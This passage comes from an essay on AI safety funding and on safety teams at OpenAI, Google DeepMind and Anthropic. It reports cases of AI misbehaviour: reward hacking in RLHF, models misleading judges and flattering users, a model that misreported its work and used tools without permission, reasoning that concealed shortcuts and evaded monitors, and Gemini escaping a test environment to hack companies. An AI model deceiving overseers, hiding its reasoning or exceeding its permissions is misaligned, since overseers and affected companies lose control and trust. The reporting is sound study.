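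Growth has also undermined the argument that brought the funder to AI, which was that the field was neglected. An extra million dollars now increases philanthropic spending on the problem by about 0.05%, compared with 10% in a field of $10 million. The case for the next grant has to rest on importance and tractability instead. Coefficient now makes reasonable arguments for both, saying that powerful AI may be only a few years away and that better models have made safety experiments more useful.

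### Paid in AI shares

The next wave of money may come from the AI companies' own staff and founders. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith in September 2026 that if donors spent 10% of this a year, they would give about $40 billion, or four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so this giving would add about 6%.

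Both the listings and the 10% are assumptions. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* expects the new donors to behave like earlier ones and pay out closer to the legal minimum. American law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5% of their assets each year, and at that rate the figure would halve to $18.5 billion. Most of it would go to other causes, as much of Coefficient's money does. Coefficient's AI grants have not reached the scale of the new global health funding that Reid (2026) announced on 30 November 2026 in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. But even a twentieth of the $18.5 billion would be $925 million a year for AI risk, close to the total Coefficient expects to spend on it in 2026.

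Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its worth rises and falls with theirs. The OpenAI Foundation is the plainest case, because most of its wealth is a 26% stake in OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* put the foundation's wealth at roughly $130 billion. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which would make it the second largest funder. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants.

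Suppose a donor holds $10 billion in one company's shares and a charity asks for $5 million to campaign for strict limits on new models. If the campaign has a 1% chance of halving the share price, it costs the donor $50 million on average, ten times the grant. This can influence even a donor who isn't cynical, by making the charity's case seem slightly less convincing than one for research that the company would welcome.

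There is a reasonable case for holding the shares anyway if AI's dangers and profits rise together. Someone who fears rapid progress in AI will most need money if progress is rapid, which is also when AI shares should be worth most. But if an accident or a new law sank the shares, critics would lose their income just when governments most wanted to hear from them. The Future Fund's grantees have already seen a donor's business and charity fail in the same week.

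There is some evidence so far that donors will fund work that opposes their own interests. Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, gave $10 million to MIRI while it was campaigning to halt the kind of work Anthropic does. In October 2026 Coefficient said that when it and Good Ventures invest in AI companies, they will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither has a financial interest in the policies they fund. The rule does not limit the shares that donors who give through Coefficient can hold. The Astralis Foundation, which supports AI safety work in Europe and Asia, goes further and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. It still expects to raise and distribute around $100 million in 2026, about a tenth of what Coefficient plans to spend.

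## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: safety teams inside the companies that build AI

Donors could pay safety researchers but could not give them a frontier model to study. OpenAI and DeepMind had such models and the computing power to train more, and they paid much better. The cloud company Lambda estimated that the computing needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have cost about $4.6 million, more than half of MIRI's total spending that year. According to tax filings reported by the New York Times, OpenAI paid its leading researcher, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was still purely a charity, which was more than MIRI spent in all of 2015.

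People who already worried about AI risk had a further reason to join these companies. If the companies were going to build advanced AI anyway, it seemed better to have worried people inside. Open Philanthropy had wanted a seat on OpenAI's board for much the same reason. Jan Leike, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, went to DeepMind and then, in 2021, to OpenAI. He later said he had thought OpenAI was the best place in the world to do alignment research. Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers, joined OpenAI after his doctorate at Berkeley. This is a respectable reason, but it holds only if the people inside can change what the company does, which a new recruit can hardly check before joining.

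### DeepMind's conditions

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In 2011 he told a LessWrong interviewer that he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Peter Thiel was DeepMind's first large investor. *DeepMind and Google*, an article in 1843 magazine, reports that he supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million the founders raised. It also reports that Thiel, by contrast, had told the Singularity Summit in 2009 that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long.

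Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for $600 million according to the same article and £400 million according to the Guardian. The founders required that Google not use their technology for military purposes and that an ethics board oversee it. Futurism, summarising the 1843 article, reported that Hassabis and his original team, not Google, controlled this board. Neither company would say who sat on it, so outsiders could not tell whether it had ever objected to anything.

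The founders then negotiated for years for more independence, perhaps through a partial spin-out or a legal structure like those nonprofits use. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google's parent, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021 and that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. DeepMind was in a weak bargaining position because it had lost £477 million in 2019 and Alphabet had written off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed.

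In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, and the combined unit now builds Gemini, Google's rival to ChatGPT. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. The Pentagon later pressed AI companies to sign contracts that did not rule out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who had earlier worked in Stuart Russell's lab, spent months trying to stop Google from signing one. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* he says he asked many senior people with reputations for caring about AI ethics and safety to act, and nearly all of them declined. Google signed in 2026. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on LessWrong, says the agreement covers almost any use the government wants, and that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that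 this would not happen.

The condition failed because nobody outside Google could enforce it. In 2014 the founders could have threatened to leave, taking with them most of what Google was paying for. By 2026 one founder worked for Microsoft, and Gemini did not depend on the other two. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its long-standing leaders.

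### A nonprofit to compete with Google

OpenAI's founders did not want Google to be the only company capable of building advanced AI. In a May 2015 email later made public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The founders announced OpenAI that December as a nonprofit with no need to earn a return for investors. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AI as capable as people at most paid work.

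Donations could not cover OpenAI's computing costs, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit company, capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and took on Microsoft as an investor. The nonprofit's board kept control of the company, including the power to dismiss its chief executive, and had a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission. Formally, this was a stronger safeguard than any DeepMind had obtained from Google.

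OpenAI's 2018 charter treated a rival's progress as a possible reason for OpenAI to withdraw from the race. By 2025, its policy allowed it to relax its own safety rules in response to a careless rival. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025) quotes its statement that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, admit the adjustment publicly, and still keep its own safeguards more protective.

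### Learning from human feedback

The most widely used product of safety research at either company is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It began as an answer to a problem Bostrom and Russell described, that people often can't write down what they want from a machine. For example, people can recognise a backflip without being able to write a good formula for one.

In June 2017 Christiano, Leike, Legg, Dario Amodei and two colleagues published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. Their simulated robot began by moving at random. A person watched two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to score clips so that its scores predicted the person's choices:

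P(person prefers A) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If the reward model scores clip A at 2 and clip B at 1, it predicts that the person will choose A about 73% of the time. If the person keeps choosing B, training adjusts the scores until the prediction matches those choices. Meanwhile, the robot practises whatever earns a high score, and the person compares new clips of its behaviour.

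The robot learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. On standard simulated-robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training with the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In a driving game, the method beat training on the game's own score because people gave credit for partial progress that the score ignored, but in another game the agent never got past the first level.

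OpenAI's announcement also described a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The method rewards whatever the judge approves of, so it reliably rewards doing the task well only if the judge can see what is happening.

OpenAI's safety researchers next tried the method on language models. In 2019 a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward, and overnight the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, because the researchers had told their human judges to give such text very low marks. By January 2022 the method worked well enough for OpenAI to sell models trained with it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers for a model to imitate.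 The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. Finally, OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which guided the last round of training. The contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed.

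ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, used nearly the same method. Safety researchers have argued since then about whether they should have developed the method. Critics argue that it made AI commercially successful, although the researchers who developed it wanted to make AI safer. They point out that OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 for more than two years without starting a race, but within weeks of ChatGPT's release Google's managers had declared an emergency, and Microsoft soon invested billions more in OpenAI.

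Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that researchers had to get the simplest method working before they could study how it fails, and that the work had not brought advanced AI much closer. He thought that if they had held back, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have come more abruptly once somebody made the models useful. Google researchers had already published a simpler way to make models follow instructions in 2021, so some company would probably have released a popular chatbot before long, and this is the strongest support for his reply. But the abrupt progress he feared came anyway in 2023, and the method does not appear to have made it more gradual.

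The method made models safer in some ways but not others. It made them much less likely to insult people or explain how to build a weapon, but it also trained them to win approval, as the robot hand had. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions that people had only a few minutes to check. After training, the model was no better at the tasks but better at convincing its judges, who accepted about 24% more bad answers on reading questions and 18% more on programming. In April 2025 OpenAI gave more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings in an update to its GPT-4o model, which then flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. Some expert testers had warned that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because trial users liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

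### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI's researchers knew that human feedback would fail once people could no longer judge a model's work. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, far more than any earlier AI risk research group had been offered.

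The team's best-known experiment, published that December as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. The small model, about as capable as GPT-2, labelled examples with many mistakes, and GPT-4 learned from those labels. Its performance should then fall somewhere between the small model's and what GPT-4 could do with correct labels:

share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student with correct labels − supervisor)

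If the supervisor gets 60% right, GPT-4 trained on correct labels gets 90%, and GPT-4 trained on the supervisor's labels gets 75%, then GPT-4 has recovered half the gap. On a set of language tasks, it recovered about a quarter of the gap, or nearly 80% when training also favored its own confident answers over the supervisor's. In predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the job of a reward model, it recovered only about 10%. The result was useful and partly discouraging, and researchers outside OpenAI could not have produced it with GPT-4 because they could not retrain the model.

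In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything near the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. The promise was also vague. If a company doubles its computing power every year, a fifth of what it had in July 2023 is a tenth of what it has a year later and a twentieth the year after that. If OpenAI meant to spread the fifth over four years, the team's share would be smaller still from the start. According to Fortune, people at OpenAI were themselves unsure which reading was right. A donor's $30 million grant is a fixed sum, but a team promised computing power inside a company has to compete each month with products that need the same machines.

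On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, with Sutskever's vote, for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board. The directors had never clearly said that the dispute was about safety, so it is not a clear example of financial interests overriding safety. Still, it showed that the board's legal power over the chief executive had little effect without the support of staff and investors.

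Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into its four-year project and said it would integrate the work more deeply into the rest of its research. Leike went to Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI in April, told Fortune that summer that about 16 people there were still working on the safety of future, more general systems, down from about 30.

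### The price of criticism

Kokotajlo could talk about this because he had refused to sign his exit papers. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or to reveal the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo believed his were worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned.

Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it released most former employees from the agreements. That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on AI companies to let employees publicly raise concerns about risk.

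Because of the agreements, outsiders could not treat former employees' silence about OpenAI before 2024 as evidence that they had been content. Former staff who were paid largely in shares also have a reason to protect the company's value, even if they signed nothing.

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, said he was leaving partly because it had become hard to publish on all the subjects he thought important. A Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI had set up a month earlier, lasted until February 2026. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026) cites a report by The Information that safety then came under the chief research officer, Mark Chen. It also notes critics' complaint that this put safety work under the people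 it should be checking.

OpenAI also changed its legal form in October 2025. Twelve former employees had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit that April, arguing that the planned restructuring would encourage the company to cut more corners on safety. Before the restructuring went ahead, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained concessions. The new company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety, and a safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a release. Unlike DeepMind's 2014 conditions, these terms have an outside enforcer.

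### What Google DeepMind publishes

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Staff also said the company was reluctant to release work that made Gemini look worse than its competitors, and had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to the company said it did not block papers on security flaws and routinely published them once the affected firm had had time to fix the flaws. Google DeepMind said it had always been committed to advancing AI research and had updated its policies to preserve its teams' ability to publish.

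A company has good reason to delay a paper that would show a competitor how to build a better model, and the delay may also reduce risk, as MIRI argued in 2018 about its own secret work. Neither reason justifies holding back unfavourable comparisons. Doing so makes the published record misleading even if every paper in it is accurate, and readers can't correct for papers that never appeared.

That spring, Google published a 145-page plan for the safety of very advanced AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Google's Safety Plan* praised the company for writing the plan down and answering objections in detail. But Google had also just released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limitations. Unlike a general plan, a model card has a deadline, because it is due when the model is released. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation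 of AI* (2025) pointed out that Google had promised such reports to several governments, most recently at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it had tested the model before release. When a card did appear, an expert on AI governance called it meagre, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published AI governance expert criticizes it*. The same article reported that OpenAI was not issuing a safety report for GPT-4.1 because, the company said, it was "not a frontier model".

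Researchers working on Gemini publish safety findings with practical consequences. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that much of the model's safety behaviour comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, and that the researchers plan to intervene at that stage. An outsider might have guessed the source of this behaviour but could not have tested the guess or changed the training.

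### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that researchers had raised concerns about the model during internal tests. It was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) quotes her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

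Here OpenAI changed a specific, costly decision because of what safety staff found, which is the kind of evidence missing from Open Philanthropy's years on OpenAI's board. The change also came at an awkward time, when OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. How much it cost the company is less clear. GPT-6 Astra had come out only that month, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November. OpenAI went some weeks without a better product on sale, but it did not give up a line of business.

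OpenAI had begun to tighten its controls before the cancellation. It stopped some training for two weeks after its models were involved in an incident at the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it restarted its largest reinforcement learning run only on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a new alignment test that a model must pass before employees may use it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the new monitoring requires 20% more computing during development. The figure matches the Superalignment promise, but this computing is used to monitor models that OpenAI is about to sell, with none set aside for research on how to control their successors.

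### A penalty on written reasoning

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to a high score. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) disclosed that in one training run, Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning too. Anca Dragan worked on the off-switch problem with Russell at Berkeley before moving to Google DeepMind to lead its safety and alignment work.

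*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's accompanying safety report. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them.

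OpenAI's researchers had found much the same in a deliberate experiment in 2025, and Google's accident confirmed their result under more natural conditions. Dragan and Popa cited the finding as a reason for Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Only a company that trains such models could have come across the finding by accident, but all of them can use it. It was easy for Google to disclose because the run was small and no part of it went into a product. OpenAI made a more uncomfortable admission about a model it was selling. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company acknowledged that this model had more control than its predecessor over what appears in its reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors in hostile tests.

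Google was less forthcoming about an incident that had victims. In May 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Gemini got onto the internet and broke into three companies. *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago* (Schoon, 2026) reports that Google confirmed this in September, following a Wall Street Journal investigation. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the escape to a testing partner's misconfiguration. Google chose the timing and wording of the other disclosure but not this one, and both embarrassed the company.

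### When safety staff prevail

OpenAI staff had doubts before a release both in 2025, with GPT-4o, and in 2026, with GPT-6.1 Astra. The GPT-4o testers' doubts rested on an impression, while the company had figures showing that users were pleased. In 2026 the safety staff had test results showing that the new model did worse than the old one. A company can overrule an impression much more easily than a failed test, particularly if it has already said that the test counts.

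The two faults also affected customers differently. People enjoy flattery, at least for a while, but no business wants a software agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI's commercial interests therefore partly aligned with its safety team's work in 2026. The Superalignment team didn't have this advantage because it was studying machines that didn't exist yet. OpenAI could refuse each of its requests for computing power without ever having to decide that the research was unimportant.

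Outside pressure had also grown. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) noted that AI agents had misbehaved at several companies that summer, and that Altman and Amodei had both publicly called for slower development earlier in September. Competition evidently didn't keep OpenAI from slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work in August, just days after Anthropic had insisted that it had no need to slow down. Safety staff had apparently reported to the research chief for months when they got the release cancelled, so that arrangement, which critics disliked, doesn't seem to have been decisive either.

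Too much changed between 2025 and 2026 for one cancelled release to show which of these conditions mattered most. A harder case would be a decision that was good for business and put the risk on people who weren't customers. Google's military agreement comes closest. Turner had no test that the agreement had to pass and no committee with the power to stop it. The senior people he asked declined to help, so he could only withhold his own work.

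## Anthropic: a company founded by safety researchers

Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, founded Anthropic in early 2021 with his sister Daniela, Christopher Olah and four other colleagues. The seven had left OpenAI together at the end of 2020 to start a competitor. According to Fortune, they left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting too much emphasis on commercial products and too little on safety. Amodei and Olah had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and members of the group had led the training of GPT-3.

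### Why safety researchers started a company

The founders explained their reasoning over several years, in interviews and in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It comes to four steps:

1. AI may soon be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how to train such systems to behave reliably.
2. Safety research needs the most capable models, because the worst problems may not appear in weaker ones.
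3. Those models cost far more than donors will pay.
4. Safety researchers must therefore raise money from investors and customers, which means running a company that can compete.

Amodei supported the second step with an example from arithmetic in Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). Models get smoothly better at predicting text as they grow, but a model with five billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion got 70 or 80% of such sums right. If the ability to deceive people appeared as suddenly, a laboratory that studied only small models would have no warning. Some safety methods also need a capable model to work. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and a weak model can't do this well enough to learn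 from it.

Amodei recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that when the founders first measured these trends, training a model cost $1,000 or $10,000, which an academic grant could cover. They expected the cost to reach $10 billion, more than Coefficient Giving has given to all its causes in its history.

The claim that safety research needs the strongest models is weaker, because it holds only for some questions. In 2025 Amodei himself said that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had competed on equal terms with the American leaders. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so a university researcher can now study a model close to the frontier without training it. This option didn't exist in 2021, and it exists now only because another company paid to train the model. Researchers can also learn little from a downloaded model about how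 its maker trained it.

The last step of the argument leaves out governments. *Core views* noted that training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, both of which taxpayers funded. No government was offering to build a frontier model for safety research in 2021, so the founders may have been right that a company was the only practical choice. But that depended on the politics of the time, which might have changed, and a successful company makes a public alternative less likely.

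### Racing and revenue

Many people in the field objected that another well-funded competitor would bring dangerous AI closer. Anthropic acknowledged the risk in *Core views*, described its approach as a balancing act, and said it generally did not publish research that would make models more capable. It had also delayed releasing the first version of Claude, its main model, after training it in the spring of 2022. Amodei says the delay lasted about six months and had real commercial consequences. ChatGPT came out in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude in 2023, when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

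A company can make it a policy to stay slightly behind its rivals only while it doesn't need customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, commented that the company makes very good models and that this is not entirely good. Anthropic's better reply today is that it can set an example. Amodei points out that other companies adopted safety policies like Anthropic's within months of its first one, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar frameworks. A company has this influence only while it is important enough for rivals to notice, which gives it another reason to keep up with them.

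A related objection is that the need for revenue will come to determine the company's decisions. In *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views*, Matuschak complained that the company had not discussed incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. He thought that a claim to resist this pressure needed a long justification. Amodei told Fortune that safety and sales have "synergies", because businesses value trust and reliability. This is true of faults that customers notice, but it doesn't protect research on faults they won't notice for years. For such research, Amodei's other example is more persuasive. Anthropic paid for Olah's research on how models work internally for about four years while it had no commercial value, and published it for competitors to use.

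The company has also made at least one decision that is hard to explain by revenue, accepting losses to keep a principle. Early in 2026, it refused the kind of Pentagon agreement that Google signed, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk.

### From the movement's donors to the stock market

Anthropic's first investors were largely people who already funded AI risk research. Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, and two of his FTX colleagues joined him. Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time, and much of the money was for computing. Together the two rounds raised more than twice what Open Philanthropy had granted to AI risk research up to 2023.

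| Date | Who paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $124 million |
| 2022 | Bankman-Fried and others | $580 million |
| From 2023 | Amazon, total commitment | up to $33 billion |
| 2026 | Investors in the last private round | $65 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Customers | $17 billion |
| November 2026 | Buyers of newly listed shares | $81.3 billion |

These backers bought shares, whereas Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant. Tallinn and Moskovitz therefore gained a great deal as Anthropic's value rose, which a grant would not have allowed. Bankman-Fried's shares were used to repay FTX's creditors. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the bankruptcy estate sold a stake of roughly 8% in 2024 for a reported $884 million.

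By September 2023 the company had raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon (Fortune, 2023). Google and Amazon also rent Anthropic the computers it trains its models on, so they are both owners and suppliers, and Google is also a rival. The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC* put the company's value at just under $1 trillion after the $65 billion round. On 1 June, Anthropic submitted its first draft papers for a stock market listing (Anthropic, 2026).

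Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and that the company still made an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing quickly, and they would make a long voluntary pause far more painful than it would have been in 2022, when the company had 40 people.

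The shares began trading on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that the company had raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier listing. The offer price was $83 a share, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gave the first day's close as just over $97. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth some $23 billion at that price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave each with more than $4 billion.

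### Who can overrule the founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form of company under Delaware law whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This protects directors from shareholders who might sue them for putting safety first, but it doesn't require directors to prioritize safety.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to supply the pressure. It is a separate body of up to five people with no financial stake in the company, and it elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic announced it in September 2023. Its first trustees included Paul Christiano; Zach Robinson, who ran a large effective altruist charity; and Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell who now chairs the trust. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other current trustees as Richard Fontaine,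 who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat is empty. The three newer trustees are probably better known in Washington than the first ones, but unlike Christiano, none of them made a career in AI safety research.

The seven founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else, including the choice of the other three directors. If most of them can't agree, the share follows the votes of ordinary shareholders, and it disappears once fewer than three founders still hold it. Amazon and Google hold shares that normally carry no vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* concludes that the details show how far Anthropic has insulated itself from investors.

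Anthropic has not insulated itself from its founders to the same degree. When the seven-member board is full, the trust's four directors have a majority of one. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still vacant in late October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, explains that under the rules before the listing, the chief executive broke ties. For at least five months, therefore, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote in a dispute between them.

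凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report on the listing, describes a further check on one of the trust's four seats. If the trust names someone to this seat or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and put the decision to a staff vote. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. The rule has a sensible purpose, since trustees choose their own successors and might one day choose badly. But the trust needs all four seats for its majority, and employees who own shares may not welcome a director who wants to delay a product.

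So far the trust has used its power to elect directors. Nobody has publicly described a case in which it or its directors stopped a release or reversed a decision. OpenAI's board used its strongest power in 2023 when it fired the chief executive, but it had to reinstate him because staff and investors took his side. Anthropic has removed most of its investors' votes, but its staff can still quit. Anthropic had not made the trust agreement public when loops wrote, although it had said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

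### The promise to stop

In March 2023, Anthropic said in *Core views* that it would soon commit to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. It published the commitment that September as the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy borrowed from biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. A model at AI Safety Level 2 poses risks comparable to those of other technologies. A Level 3 model might let an unskilled person do things with biological weapons that would otherwise take a doctorate in virology. Amodei estimated that without safeguards, such a model could raise the number of people able to do this from tens of thousands to tens of millions.

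In the first version, Anthropic promised to test its models at set intervals and to pause training if a model's abilities outran the safeguards for its level. It also promised to define Level 4 before it trained a Level 3 model, so that nobody could tailor the next standard to an existing model.

Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 to make it more flexible, and allowed up to six months between rounds of tests instead of three. After a year of using the policy, it admitted some small lapses, such as finishing one set of tests a few days late. Revised versions also dropped the promise to define Level 4 in advance. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that "our commitments have held up pretty well".

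The policy had its clearest effect that May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections. The company could not rule out that the model had reached the Level 3 threshold, so it tightened security and added filters to block help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports the tests that the policy required, along with the company's first detailed assessment of a model's alignment. About a week before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft of a model by sophisticated insiders. The standard was still demanding, but critics reasonably objected that the company had relaxed it just before having to meet it.

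In February 2026 the third version dropped the central promise, that Anthropic would pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. The company gave three reasons. Tests were too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others of the danger. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company could not achieve the security needed at the highest levels without help from governments. Jared Kaplan, a founder, told Time that stopping while competitors went ahead would help nobody. In place of the old promise, Anthropic promised to publish a safety plan and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

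Kaplan's argument is serious, because if only the most careful developer stops, the others take the lead. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and could have foreseen that not all of them would wait. A promise to stop is valuable only when the company has strong reasons not to stop, and Anthropic withdrew this one before ever having to keep it. Regular reports let outsiders find mistakes, which a promise alone does not, but they can't make the company act on those findings.

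### Research on Claude's own training

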